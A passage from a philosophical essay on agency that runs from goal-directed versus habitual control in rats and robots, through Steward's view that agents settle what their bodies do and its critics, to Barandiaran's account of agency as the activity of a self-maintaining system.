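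The values of actions further from the reward take even longer to change. Suppose a rat has to press a lever and then walk to a tray to eat, and that, without discounting, both steps start with a value of 10. On the first trial after the food becomes worthless, the value of eating falls to 9, but the value of pressing stays at 10 because the stored value of eating had not yet changed when the rat reached the tray. On the second trial, the value of pressing falls only to 9.9.

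### What the rats did

Psychologists used this test on animals before anyone used it on robots. In experiments published in 1982, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, some until they had earned 100 pellets and others until they had earned 500. He then gave some rats in each group pellets away from the lever, followed by an injection that made them ill, until they no longer wanted the pellets. When the rats could press the lever again, those with less training pressed it less if they had been made ill. Among the rats with more training, the illness made little difference.

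The lever delivered no pellets during the final test, so the rats could not learn by trial and error to stop pressing because a nauseating pellet followed. Without pellets, a rat that pressed purely out of habit would slow down at the same rate whether or not the pellets had made it ill. A difference between the two groups therefore shows that the pressing depended on something the rats had learned about the pellets elsewhere.

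Later work suggests that training does not erase the capacity for goal-directed control. Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross reported in 2003 that when they temporarily shut down one region at the front of the brain, heavily trained rats again became sensitive to the food's value. The evidence in people is weaker. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five failed attempts to produce habits through extra training, so practice may not turn human goals into habits at any fixed rate.

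### Putting both into a robot

A robot could use habits where they are good enough and plan otherwise. In *Integration of Action, Joint Action and Learning in Robot Cognitive Architectures* (2016), Khamassi, Girard and colleagues, including Pacherie and Raja Chatila, reviewed attempts to combine levels of action in one machine, from planning towards a goal down to reflexes. They argue that such integration is necessary and sufficient for a robot to monitor its own performance at a basic level, which makes its behaviour more flexible. Working robots can support the claim that integration is sufficient, but it is hard to see how examples could show that it is necessary.

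The group's robots have three layers. The decision layer contains a planner and a habit learner, which the group calls experts, and a "meta-controller" that chooses between them. The executive layer turns the chosen action into a sequence of skills, such as avoiding obstacles, and the functional layer runs the sensors and motors. Both experts learn from every action, including those the other selected.

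In *Respective Advantages and Disadvantages of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Renaudo, Girard and colleagues, 2015), a simulated robot had to push blocks off a conveyor belt. The planner did much better when it started each decision from its previous estimates instead of recalculating everything, even after the belt sped up. It also needed less time. This resembles Bratman's reason for having intentions, but the planner kept a table of values and was not committed to any course of action. In some of the 50 runs, a habit learner beat the planner, whose model of the task was partly wrong because the robot's perception and the belt were not synchronised.

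Chatila and colleagues then tried the combination on a real wheeled robot that had to find the middle of an arena. Their meta-controller favoured whichever expert needed less computation and had less left to learn. The habit learner learned faster when it shared control with the planner than when it was alone, but the planner, which needed about ten times as much computation, made most of the decisions.

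Dromnelle, Renaudo and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing computational cost during robot navigation and human-robot interaction*, changed how the meta-controller decides. It now gives each expert the score

−[H + e^(−7h) × C]

and tends to choose the one with the higher score. H measures how undecided that expert is between the available actions, h measures the same thing for the habit learner, and C is the expert's recent computing time. When the habit learner is very undecided, e^(−7h) is close to zero and cost hardly matters. As its preferences become settled, the factor rises towards 1, and the expensive planner has to justify its cost.

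They tested this first in simulation, using a map that the robot had made of a real arena. Before the robot found the reward, the habit learner controlled most of the exploration, because its rule for updating values left it less undecided than the planner. Once the robot had found the reward, the planner took over. By about the 800th action, the habit learner had learned enough from the planner's choices to take control again. After 1,600 actions the experimenters moved the reward or blocked a corridor, and the same sequence repeated. With the blocked corridor, the combined robot collected about as much reward as a robot that always planned, with less than half the computation. If it strayed from its usual route, the planner usually guided it back. A real robot showed the same pattern of control, although its habitual routes were less complete.

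Dromnelle and colleagues used the same settings in two simulated tasks involving people. In one, a simulated teacher praised the robot or took over its arm while it sorted coloured cubes. They had planned to use human participants, but the lockdowns of 2020 prevented this. When the teacher made mistakes, performance fell most in a robot with only the habit learner. It fell less in the robot with both experts, which used about a tenth of the computation needed for planning alone. These results support the design, but its ability to handle human inconsistency has been tested only with simulated people.

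None of these robots has an intention in Cohen and Levesque's sense. The planner calculates which action has the highest value now and may recalculate at the next step. A system can therefore have goal-directed control without having intentions, because it can choose each action by its expected result without committing to it. The delivery robot's program does commit itself, but it doesn't learn. The group's robots come closer to Pacherie's account of intention when they work with someone else.

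### Working with a person

In *Key Elements for Human-Robot Joint Action*, Clodic, Pacherie and colleagues (2017) ask what a robot would need to know to build a tower with a person. The two sit face to face, and each can reach only some of the blocks. Together they have to stack four blocks in order and put a pyramid on top.

They point out that the decision, executive and functional layers common in robots resemble Pacherie's distal, proximal and motor intentions. Engineers had been using layered designs since the 1990s, before Pacherie published her model, so the similarity is not a sign that they copied her theory. It may only reflect a problem that any moving agent faces, since planning takes time and movements have to be quick.

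To build the tower, the robot needs separate models of itself and its human partner, including what each can see and reach. When the person's arm moves, the robot has to interpret the movement as handing over a block, not just detect it. It also has to represent both partners' tasks to predict what the person will do next and how that will affect its own part. If she drops a block on the robot's side of the table, the robot could push it back to help her finish what she was doing. It could also place the block on the tower for her, which requires it to represent their shared goal.

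Chatila and colleagues describe a robot with some of these abilities. Together with a person, it has to clear a table, wipe it and put the books back. The robot keeps an estimate of what the person believes about the task. If he left the room while the robot was wiping the table and is now back but doing nothing, the robot can infer that he doesn't know the table is clean and tell him. It doesn't tell him things he could see for himself. The researchers supplied the robot's models of the world, the task and the person in advance rather than having it learn them.

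Some philosophers think that joint action requires more than good prediction. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who act together are jointly committed, so each owes it to the other to do her part. Clodic and colleagues ask how a robot could express such a commitment, or notice that its partner had given up, but leave these questions open. *Results*, the later summary of the JointAction4HRI project, describes a new architecture for collaborative robots and a test adapted from psychology, the Director Task, which requires a robot to take another's perspective. The architecture can perform the task when nothing unusual happens, but the project did not get as far as implementing commitments.

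One obstacle is that a commitment is useful only if the other person believes it. According to JointAction4HRI, Víctor Fernández Castro and Pacherie argue that people keep their commitments mainly because they need to belong, and only partly to protect their reputations. A robot can easily record that it has promised to hold the tower steady, but it is harder to give it a credible reason to keep that promise.

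### Having an intention or modelling one

Suppose that the delivery robot's program really does everything Bratman said intentions do. Does the robot then intend to deliver the parcel?

People who define mental states by what those states do have good reason to say that a planning program can have intentions, since on their view nothing more is required. Others reply that a program can simulate something without being an instance of it. John Searle argued in 1980 that we should not expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything, just as nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. But the comparison with rain is less convincing for a robot that moves real parcels, because its commitment has the effects in the world that a courier's would have.

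A related worry is that the labels make a program seem to have mental states it lacks. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then took the names as evidence. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether it still seemed impressive. The case for calling the robot committed survives this test fairly well, because the robot still won't go to the basement if we rename its list of intentions "G0034". The case for saying it has beliefs is weaker. An entry that means "the lift is out of order" to the programmer could be an arbitrary mark in the program, as long as the right sensor signal produces it and it triggers the right plans. Cohen and Levesque's definition leaves open whether those connections are enough to make it a belief about the lift.

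Chatila and colleagues call current robots "zombies" that carry out tasks "without understanding what they are doing", although Khamassi and Chatila had spent years giving robots the planning and self-monitoring described above. The group thinks that understanding a mug partly means knowing what one could do with it, and that a robot would have to learn this by handling objects and finding out what its own movements cause. The robot would also need to know which skills it has and to reason about its own reasoning.

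However, they hope to build every capacity on this list, so their remark does not support the view that a machine could only ever model an intention. They think a better design might give robots understanding, but admit that nobody has yet validated the complete architecture. It is also unclear why an intention should require all these capacities. Pacherie's motor intentions guide a hand without any self-awareness, so a robot that lacks it might still have intentions of that kind.

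Khamassi (2021), in *Quelques questions éthiques autour du développement de l'autonomie décisionnelle en intelligence artificielle*, makes a more limited criticism of the navigating robot. The robot selects its own direction and learns which decision strategy works best, which he counts as a degree of autonomy. But he denies that it is fully autonomous, because the experimenter still sets the goal. He may be right about autonomy, but an agent can intend to achieve a goal that someone else set, as a courier does when she delivers a parcel on instruction.

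Experiments on animals make the dispute harder to avoid. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990) that an animal acts intentionally if its behaviour depends on a desire for a result and a belief that the action will bring it about. In experiments where rats press a lever for food, researchers test for the desire by making the food worthless and for the belief by breaking the connection between pressing and food. In both tests, they check whether the rat stops pressing. Heyes and Dickinson credited rats with intentional action on these grounds.

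The robot's planner would pass comparable tests. If we set the stored reward for a location to zero, the planner assigns no value to the route there, even before the robot has moved. If we change the stored connections between places, it finds another route. Anyone who accepts this kind of evidence for the rat but rejects it for the robot has to say what else the rat has. An obvious candidate is the need to eat, since the robot's reward is just a number someone entered.

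## Agency as an animal's power to settle what its body does: Steward

Besides its need to eat, the rat might differ from the robot in having the power to settle, at the moment it acts, what its body will do. Helen Steward, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, holds that animals have this power, a view she set out in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) and several papers. She concludes from it that if determinism is true, there are no agents at all, which most philosophers of action reject.

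Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Philosophers have mostly worried about whether it threatens free will and moral responsibility. They usually assume that actions are common, even among animals such as dogs, and question only whether some human actions are free in a special sense. In *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, Steward (2012) argues that determinism would rule out agency itself, a position she calls agency incompatibilism. Since only agents can be responsible for anything, determinism would then rule out responsibility too, whether or not blame would be fair. Her compatibilist opponents think agency can exist even if determinism is true.

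### What is wrong with the causal theory

The causal theory of action fits determinism well, because a belief and a desire could cause a movement in the right way even if every event in the chain made the next one inevitable. Steward therefore begins by attacking the theory.

Steward first objects to the phrase "in the right way", which causal theorists need because of cases like the nervous climber. She knows of no clearly non-circular account of it that survives counterexamples. She suspects it may only mean "in the way that makes the agent the source of the movement". If so, causal theorists have used the idea of an agent to explain what an agent is.

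Steward also thinks the causal theory leaves out much of what people do. They wander up and down a room for no particular reason, jiggle a foot or twiddle a pen. Some of these movements are rhythmic and well controlled, so they don't look like spasms, but it is hard to say which belief and desire caused them. A causal theorist can always suggest an unconscious desire to be pacing, but that means crediting people with desires for things they do not want in any ordinary sense. It is also more obvious that many animals act than that they have beliefs and intentions.

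This second complaint applies more to Davidson than to Pacherie, whose motor intentions can guide a movement without any belief or desire behind it. Davidson's followers can also reply that a typist does not need a separate intention for each letter, since her intention to type covers them all. That reply is less helpful for twiddling a pen, which is not part of any larger plan.

Steward's most ambitious charge is that the causal theory "cheats". Its defenders promise to explain action using only events and states, without mentioning agents, but they describe the effect as a *bodily* movement. We say that only some things "have" bodies, and Steward thinks these are the things we already regard as owning and directing their parts. Similarly, she argues, we understand beliefs and desires as belonging to somebody, and we attribute them to that person because of what she does. It is therefore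 unclear to Steward whether we still know what we are talking about when these states are supposed to replace the person who has them.

If she is right, nobody can *define* action without mentioning agents, but it does not follow that actions consist of anything more than events and states. People understood the word "water" long before they knew that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen. Causal theorists could likewise say that they are investigating what actions are made of rather than defining the word.

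### Two-way powers and settling

Steward's own account starts from the agent. Someone can have excellent reasons for getting out of bed, decide to do it and still lie there. In Steward's view, even a firm desire or decision is not enough by itself to produce a voluntary movement, because the person still has to make the movement. Until she does, she has a two-way power, meaning that she can either exercise it or refrain in the same circumstances.

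When a person gets up, she settles whether she will be out of bed at seven. To settle a matter, in this sense, is to bring about one of several open possibilities by acting. The agent need not have considered the matter beforehand. In *Free Will*, Steward and Law's 2023 interview, Steward contrasts herself with the cup on her desk, which cannot settle anything.

Steward says that an action is an agent's causing of something else, in the first place a movement or change in the agent's own body. She does not say that agents cause their actions, because we could then ask how they do so, and the answer "by acting" would start a regress.

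On Steward's view, animals can have two-way powers even though instinct drives so much of their behaviour. A bored cat that has just spotted a mouse may be unable to refrain from stalking it, but the cat can still go one way or another around an obstacle, move a little faster or slower, and wait a longer or shorter time before pouncing. Similarly, a mother whose children are trapped in a burning house may be unable to stay outside, but it can still be open whether she uses the front door or the back.

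For Steward, then, something counts as an action only if the agent could have refrained from it under *some* description, such as "moving in precisely this way". This is more complicated than saying that an agent could always have done otherwise, because whether an event was avoidable depends on how we describe it. Davidson held the same about whether an event was intentional. Steward's principle rules out any action that earlier events and the laws of nature made inevitable in every detail.

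Harry Frankfurt devised a famous type of case that seems to show that people can be responsible for what they do even if they have no alternative. Gunnar plans to shoot Ridley. Cosser wants Ridley dead too, so he puts a device in Gunnar's brain that will give him an irresistible desire to shoot if his resolve weakens. Gunnar shoots Ridley without wavering, and Cosser never uses the device. Steward accepts that Gunnar could not have avoided shooting Ridley. But if Cosser had intervened, she argues, the shooting would not have been Gunnar's *action*, because Cosser would have settled whether it took place. Gunnar therefore had the alternative of not performing that action. A causal theorist would reply that a desire can produce an action wherever it came from. How we judge the case therefore depends on which theory of action we already accept.

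Other philosophers object that such alternatives are too trivial to matter. An addict who injects heroin into his right arm is no more to blame because he could have used his left. Steward agrees, but says she never claimed that the alternatives make people blameworthy. Her claim is that without them there would be no agent to blame.

### The marks of an agent

Steward doesn't offer necessary and sufficient conditions for action. Philosophers have failed to find such conditions for knowledge, perception and meaning, and she sees no reason to expect more success with action. She does give one necessary condition, that an action cannot be inevitable in every detail, but she doesn't claim that this condition is sufficient.

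What she describes instead is a concept in the psychologist's sense, a way in which the mind sorts things, whether or not there is a word for it. Young children often insist that people are not animals. Yet they expect people and animals alike to breathe, eat and feel pain, so they already have a concept that covers both. Steward thinks that our concept of an agent is of this kind, and that it develops from the way infants process the movements of animals. Steward (2014), in *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*, quotes the list from her book, which says that the mature concept has roughly four features:

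- An agent can move all or part of "something we are inclined to think of as its body".
- It is "a centre of some form of subjectivity", which means that it has at least a rudimentary point of view.
- It has at least simple intentional states, meaning states directed at something, such as trying, wanting and perceiving.
- It settles certain matters about how its body moves, so its actions are not merely the inevitable consequence of what came before.

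The concept conflicts with determinism because of its fourth feature, which Steward expected to be the most controversial. She cites experiments by the philosopher Shaun Nichols, whose results suggest that people think an agent could have done something else, whereas an inanimate object had to do what it did. But she has reservations about how he framed the question. The results also don't show what people mean by "could have done something else", and compatibilists have their own account of that.

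Steward applies the concept to animals above "a certain level of complexity". She doesn't draw an exact line, but cats are clearly above it. Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, takes her view to cover cows and spiders, and perhaps earthworms. Steward puts humans and at least the higher animals on one side of a divide and "merely mechanistic systems" on the other, although she adds that it may be better to think of a spectrum. She holds that only humans are morally responsible, mainly because other animals lack the necessary understanding.

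Showing that people think about cats in this way does not show that cats are like that. Steward argues that the concept probably evolved because it is useful, and that the simplest explanation of its usefulness is that animals work differently from inanimate things. This is weak support for the fourth feature, because a concept that treats a cat's next move as open would be just as useful if the move were determined by causes that no observer could keep track of.

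### From self-moving animals to an open future

The central argument of Steward's book has three premises, which Eagle, in *AJP Book Note*, sets out in his review. Slightly reworded, it goes like this:

1. If determinism is true everywhere, the future is not open.
2. If some animals move themselves, the future is open.
3. Some animals move themselves.
4. So determinism is not true everywhere.

The first premise is close to a definition. Eagle accepts that it is true in some sense of "open", but he is less sure that this is the sense people normally care about. The third seems easy to confirm from everyday experience with animals such as cats.

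The second premise needs its own argument. An animal moves itself by acting, and in acting it settles something about how it moves. But no animal can settle what is already settled. If a cat settles at noon whether it will pass to the left of a flowerpot, then until noon it must have been possible for it to pass on either side.

Clarke makes the notion of settling more exact. In his reconstruction, an action performed at time *t* settles at *t* whether *p* is the case if two conditions hold:

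- given the laws of nature, the action guarantees that *p* is true or guarantees that it is false;
- given the laws of nature, nothing before *t* guarantees either.

If determinism is true, the state of the world long before the cat was born guarantees that it will pass to the left of the flowerpot. The same holds for every detail of every animal's movements. The second condition is then never met, so no animal ever settles anything or acts.

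An event can meet both conditions without being an action. According to Clarke, Steward allows that when an unstable atom spontaneously emits a particle, the emission can settle matters too, although the atom is not an agent. Agency therefore requires more than an open future. The animal itself has to settle what its body does, and Steward needs to explain what this adds to the events inside it.

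### How a whole animal can act on its parts

Steward's agents are animals made entirely of physical stuff, and she does not appeal to a soul to explain what they do. Everything they do consists of changes in their bodies, which makes it hard to see what is left for the animal to do. When a computer opens a program, changes in its circuits completely explain what appears on the screen, even though we may say that the computer changed it. Neurons seem to explain an animal's movements in the same way. Jaegwon Kim put the problem generally by asking why, if a higher-level thing arises from certain lower-level conditions, those conditions don't cause everything it appears to cause.

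Steward's answer starts from the problem of explaining coincidence. To type a paragraph, she must have eight fingers over the right keys at the right times, stay upright in her chair, keep her eyes on the screen and think of what to say. An enormous number of events in her brain and muscles must occur together or in the right order. We could explain each event by an earlier one, but the earlier events would form an equally complicated combination, and we would still not know why they fitted together.

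Explaining why each of several events happened may not explain why they happened together. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to a well for a drink, meets some ruffians who happen to be there, and is killed. We might be able to say exactly what brought him there and what brought them, even if there was no reason why they arrived together. There would have been a reason if the ruffians' accomplice had told him when to go. Steward thinks typing must involve something corresponding to the accomplice, since all the parts of the process can't occur together by sheer luck.

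In Steward's view, an animal is the top level in a hierarchy of systems. Cells form tissues, tissues form organs and organs form larger systems such as the digestive system, and at each level the whole constrains its parts. The animal can leave many of its activities to habit or instinct. A practised swimmer, for example, does not have to think about when to breathe, but she does have to respond when somebody slower is in her lane or the fire alarm goes off. Steward suggests that agency evolved because complex, mobile animals needed this sort of discretion over their own subsystems.

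Philosophers call the influence of a whole on its parts downward or top-down causation. In Steward's view, when an animal tries to dance, its trying coordinates the relevant parts of its motor system, and this happens as part of the trying rather than after it. She insists that downward causation isn't an extra push at the start of a chain of neural events.

Steward accepts that an animal's higher-level properties may depend on its physical ones, so that two physically identical animals would be identical in every other way. But she denies that this shows which level explains what happens next. For instance, the neurons involved in holding a certain belief might change over the years, while the brain as a whole works to preserve the belief. Someone who looked only at individual neurons would not see why one arrangement followed another.

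The argument from coincidence gives a good reason to explain some events at a higher level, but it applies to more than animals. A computer's operating system also coordinates thousands of processes that would otherwise interfere with one another, and engineers explain many of these processes by their function in the whole. Steward finds limited forms of downward causation even in wheels and whirlpools. She claims that agency involves a special form, in which it remains open at each moment whether the agent will use its power. She has called her account of this programmatic, and admits that in her "darker moments" the prospect of a workable theory looks hopeless even to her.

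### Can something be settled twice?

Randolph Clarke is willing to call cows and spiders agents, and he grants for the sake of argument that agents settle things. But he denies that they must settle things in a sense that conflicts with determinism.

Suppose someone wonders whether Oswald acted alone in killing Kennedy. He reads about it, talks to people who know the subject, and makes up his mind. At that moment he settles what he believes. If determinism is true, conditions in the distant past had already guaranteed that he would come to believe this, but those conditions were not his making up his mind. Clarke sees no contradiction in saying that the matter was always settled in one sense and that he only now settled it in another.

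Clarke finds the same flexibility in the phrase "up to you". If a student asks whether she may take her courses in a certain order, and the handbook has no rule about it, he might tell her that it is up to her. It is implausible that saying this would commit him to a view about physics.

In her reply, Steward concedes two points. In the book, she tried to isolate the sense of "settle" she needed by speaking of settling a matter *at a time*, and she agrees that this does not work, because the same ambiguity comes back. She also agrees that she was too quick to assume that all compatibilists would use the causal theory to explain settling. Clarke's objection does not depend on that theory, since a determinist can accept that whole animals cause their movements.

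But Steward says she did argue for her own reading. She holds that which concept of agency people have is an empirical question, and in her book she answers it with evidence from developmental psychology and intuitions that philosophers often express. This clarifies her disagreement with Clarke but doesn't resolve it. An infant who expects a hand to behave differently from a ball distinguishes agents from objects, but to support Steward over Clarke, an experiment would have to show that people stop calling something an agent when they learn that earlier causes made every detail of its movement inevitable.

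### Bishop and Beebee on the agent's contribution

John Bishop, who defends the causal theory, agrees with Steward that an agent's causing something consists entirely in the activity of her parts. But he finds it hard to accept that the agent literally controls her neurons and hormones. Steward compares the agent to a driver who causes the clutch plates to move by pressing the clutch pedal, even if she has never heard of clutch plates. Steward concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because the driver isn't made of clutch plates, whereas actions take place in the same body as their effects.

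They also disagree about what "in the right way" requires. A person's intention might lead to the intended movement only because a benevolent and all-knowing helper makes sure that it does. In that case, the person does not seem to be acting. Bishop excludes such cases by requiring that feedback about the movement return to the person's own central processes. Steward replies that the helper could read the feedback there and make the corrections. *The agent* must use the feedback, and if we add that requirement, we are again explaining agency by mentioning an agent.

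Steward's reply also raises a question about Pacherie's model, although she does not apply it to that model herself. The comparisons that keep a reaching hand on course explain well how the movement is controlled, but we can still ask what makes that control the person's. A causal theorist could require the whole loop to run inside the person's body. Steward would presumably object that we can't identify a person's body without already knowing who the agent is.

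In *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, Beebee (2014) objects that downward causation doesn't require an open future. Suppose the state of Jane's neurons guarantees that her hand will reach into the fridge. It may still be true that her hand moves because she wants a beer. If she hadn't wanted one, her hand would have stayed where it was, whereas slightly different neural activity might have produced the same movement. On some theories of causation, this is enough to make her desire a cause of the movement. Steward already holds that a car can demolish a wall even though facts about its speed and weight also explain the damage, and Beebee asks why an agent couldn't likewise move her arm even though facts about her neurons guarantee that it will move.

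Steward answers that agency requires more than causal relevance. A stone's mass can help to explain why a window broke, but that does not make the stone an agent. Similarly, facts about Jane's desires may be causally relevant to her movement, but Jane herself has to cause it in the special way that settles what will happen. Steward also says that she never meant to claim that all downward causation requires indeterminism. She accepts that a whirlpool could be deterministic, but holds that an agent could not. Her case therefore still depends on her account of settling, about which she and Clarke disagree.

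Beebee also points out that Steward denies more than determinism. In Steward's view, the laws limit what an agent can do without even fixing how likely the agent is to do each thing. But if settling requires only that nothing earlier guarantee the outcome, fixed probabilities short of certainty should be compatible with settling. Steward doesn't answer this directly. She says Beebee has made her see that her central commitment is to indeterminism itself, which she finds plausible for independent reasons.

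### Luck

Many compatibilists think that indeterminism would weaken agency. Peter van Inwagen, who is not a compatibilist, illustrated the worry with a thought experiment. A woman has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and she tells the truth. God then repeatedly returns the universe to its exact state a minute before her choice and lets it run again. If her choice is undetermined, she might lie in about half of the replays. Nothing about her beforehand explains why she lies in some replays and tells the truth in others, so what she does begins to look like a matter of luck.

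Steward thinks this is a serious problem for anyone who keeps the causal theory but makes the link between mental states and movements less reliable. On that view, an agent would have an intention and then have to wait and see whether it led to anything. On Steward's own account there is nothing to wait for, because the agent settles the matter by acting.

Steward also does not require that a person with overwhelming reasons to tell the truth might just as easily have lied. As Clarke notes, Steward agrees with compatibilists about many uses of "she could have decided otherwise". Often we mean only that nobody forced the person and that her ability to make decisions was working properly, so she could have decided differently if she had seen good reason to. This can be true even if there was no chance that she would lie.

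These points reduce the problem but don't remove it. The cat is in exactly the same state beforehand in every replay, yet it goes left of the flowerpot in some and right in others. Steward has to explain why this difference is the cat's doing, when the atom's emission of a particle merely happens. She answers that the whole cat exercises control over its parts. Her reply to the luck objection therefore depends on her account of downward causation, which she admits is unfinished.

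### Can an argument about cats refute determinism?

Whether determinism is true seems to be a question for physicists. We also seem to know that there are agents, whatever physicists may discover. But if agency and determinism are incompatible, then either a philosopher can refute a physical theory by reflection alone, or physicists could discover that nobody has ever done anything. Steward calls this argument perhaps the chief obstacle to a fair hearing for her view.

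In response, she accepts that physicists may one day show that determinism is true, but denies that only physicists can answer the question. Determinism, she argues, is a thesis about all facts, including those about stock markets, revolutions and the bottle of sun lotion on her desk. To draw a conclusion about all of these from the laws of physics, we need the further claim that physical facts and laws fix all the other facts. This is a metaphysical claim, which philosophers are entitled to dispute.

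In the interview, Stephen Law suggests to Steward that there is good inductive evidence for determinism. When a planet strays from its predicted path, astronomers typically find another planet pulling on it, and the second planet obeys the same laws. Steward replies that planets are an unusually orderly sample. She borrows the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's example of a hundred-dollar bill dropped in St Mark's Square in Venice. Nobody can predict accurately where it will land, even if they know the wind speed and direction. Steward accepts that the laws of physics apply to her without exception, but thinks they constrain what she does without determining it.

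The banknote example shows that our predictions are limited, which a determinist can accept. Steward does establish that nobody has shown determinism to be true of animals. This defends her view against the charge that science has already refuted it, but does not show that the view is correct.

Eagle's objection is harder to answer. Before Darwin, people thought that a well-adapted animal was one that an intelligent being had fitted to its surroundings. When biologists found that no such being was needed, they gave up the old explanation but went on calling animals well adapted. Eagle thinks we would likewise go on calling animals agents if physicists discovered that deterministic laws govern every particle in their bodies, and concludes that our concept of agency can't be Steward's.

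Steward's stated response to that situation seems to support him. She writes that if the physics were incontrovertible, she would have to withdraw the claim that agency is essentially indeterministic, but she does not say that she would stop believing in agents. So she appears to be more confident that animals act than that action requires an open future. If so, the argument gives us less reason to reject determinism than its form suggests.

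### What she says about machines

Steward mentions machines mostly for contrast. She writes that no clock, computer or mobile phone "has" a body, because we speak of an owner and a body owned only where we detect something like animal life. She thinks deterministic explanations are sufficient for vacuum cleaners, lawnmowers and even computers. People sometimes apply parts of the concept of agency to inanimate things, as children do with dolls and adults with shapes moving on a screen, but she regards these uses as partial or metaphorical. She says that all the agents we know of are animals, and she is "sceptical about the coherence" of the idea of any other kind.

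Steward expresses doubt here but does not prove that machines could never act. The conclusions below about particular machines are inferred from her view. The delivery robot's program chose between the lift and the ramp. If that program and the sensor readings together fix every movement the robot makes, the robot settles nothing in her sense, however well it plans and however firmly it sticks to its plans. Adding some chance to the program would not be enough either, since chance does not make the atom an agent.

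Her point about bodies is harder to apply to robots. The first feature on her list concerns what "we are inclined to think of" as a body, and many people would be inclined to say that a four-legged robot has one. Steward could dismiss this as another partial use of the concept, as with the dolls. But she relies on the same sort of inclination as evidence that cats are agents, so she needs an independent reason to trust it about cats but not about robots. A language-model agent that only sends commands to other programs is an easier case for her, because it is unclear whether it has a body to move.

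Steward's argument about settling has no premise about flesh or cells, so it would not by itself rule out agency in a machine that coordinated its own subsystems as a whole, with real discretion over how it moved. To exclude such a machine, Steward would have to rely on the subjectivity and simple wants that she expects an agent to have, or on the claim that only a living thing can be organised in the way agency requires.

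## Agency as the activity of a self-maintaining system

Steward appeals to how living things are organised, but leaves that part of her account unfinished. Xabier Barandiaran, Matteo Mossio and others have tried to specify the organisation an agent needs. They hold that something acts only if its own activity keeps it in existence, as a bacterium's does, and only if its dealings with its surroundings are part of that activity.

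They start with chemistry and ask what has to be added before something counts as acting. Their approach also explains what the rat might have that the robot lacks. The rat's body will break down without food, whereas the robot will remain intact whether its reward is 10 or 0.

### How a cell's parts keep one another going

A rock lasts without doing anything, because physical forces hold it together. A tornado lasts only while energy flows through it, and its own swirling pattern helps to keep it going. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) thinks agency had to develop from systems like the tornado. But a tornado is still too simple to be an agent. When the weather changes, it disappears and can do nothing to prevent this. Unlike a cell, it also has no parts with different jobs.

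His model of a protocell, a simple forerunner of the living cell, has three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food from outside and W is waste. M is a molecule that joins with others of its kind to form a membrane around the rest. One molecule of A turns into B and gives off waste. B turns into C and releases a piece of membrane, and C combines with food to make two molecules of A. So each turn of the loop uses up one molecule of food and leaves the cell with one more A and one more piece of the membrane that keeps the loop's ingredients together.

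The reactions also have to run at suitable rates. Membrane molecules decay, so B has to replace them fast enough to keep the cell from disintegrating. The membrane has to let food in slowly enough that the cell doesn't burst, but fast enough that the loop doesn't run down. Philosophers call such a system precarious because each of its processes would eventually stop without the others.

According to defenders of this view, precariousness gives the cell goals of its own. If B produces too little membrane, something has gone wrong *for the cell*, whether or not anyone is observing it. A cell can fail to do what its survival requires, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. Mossio and others borrow Kant's description of an organism as "cause and effect of itself". A machine's parts exist because somebody wanted the machine for something, so its purpose comes from outside. The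 cell's own activity produces its parts, and its purpose is to keep that activity going.

### The three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), turned this idea into a definition. They thought that most existing definitions, including Russell and Norvig's, relied on words such as "sensing" and "acting" that were as much in need of explanation as "agent". What the definitions had in common was the idea of a system doing something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. From this they derived three conditions, which they consider individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

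- individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings by its own activity;
- interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its interaction with its surroundings;
- normativity: the system regulates that interaction by norms that arise from its own upkeep.

The argument for individuality starts from the need to distinguish an agent from its environment. A table, a pen, a computer and a lamp form a "workplace" only because we group them together. The parts of a clock are physically connected, but what belongs to it *as a clock* still depends on people who want to know the time. If an agent's boundary always depended on an observer, the observer's boundary would depend on another observer, and so on for ever. An organism stops this regress by producing its own boundary.

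Barandiaran and colleagues also give a test for what is inside that boundary. A process belongs to the system if it depends on at least one other process in the network and makes at least one other possible. Sunlight makes a plant's growth possible but doesn't depend on the plant, so it belongs to the environment. If the test works, it answers one of Steward's complaints, because it defines an agent's body without referring to agents.

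It is harder to say what makes a system the *source* of an interaction. Where the energy comes from is not a reliable test, because gliding is something a bird does even though the wind supplies nearly all the energy. Statistical signs that changes in the system come before changes in its surroundings may also fail to identify the source, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in almost the same way, except for a split second at the start.

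The paper therefore defines the source of an interaction as whatever changes the conditions under which it takes place:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions that determine how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the system and the environment each influence the other. The third describes an interval T in which the state of the system changes some of those conditions, p. The diver brings about such a change when her muscles end her contact with solid ground and gravity then pulls her down.

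The paper acknowledges as a weakness that the person building the model often decides what counts as a condition and what counts as an ordinary variable. This is awkward for a theory meant to define agents without relying on an observer.

The normativity requirement excludes movements such as the tremors of Parkinson's disease, which come from a person's own self-maintaining body but don't serve any of the person's norms. Asymmetry is also needed, because when a cat keeps her kitten warm, the kitten is an individual and the warmth is good for it, but the mother is the one acting.

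### A bacterium and a thermostat

A bacterium swimming towards sugar is the standard example of an agent that meets all three conditions. It moves by rotating its flagella, which are long, thin filaments. When they turn one way it swims fairly straight, and when they reverse it tumbles and sets off in a new direction. The bacterium tumbles less often when the sugar concentration has been rising, so it tends to end up where there is more sugar. It only detects whether the concentration is rising or falling, and doesn't need a map or any sense of where it is.

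The bacterium is an individual because its metabolism produces its membrane and the molecules that carry out the metabolism. It is the source of the interaction because it changes how its flagella turn and so affects what it will meet next. It meets the normativity condition because it needs the sugar to keep itself going. Sugar is food only for something with a metabolism that can use it.

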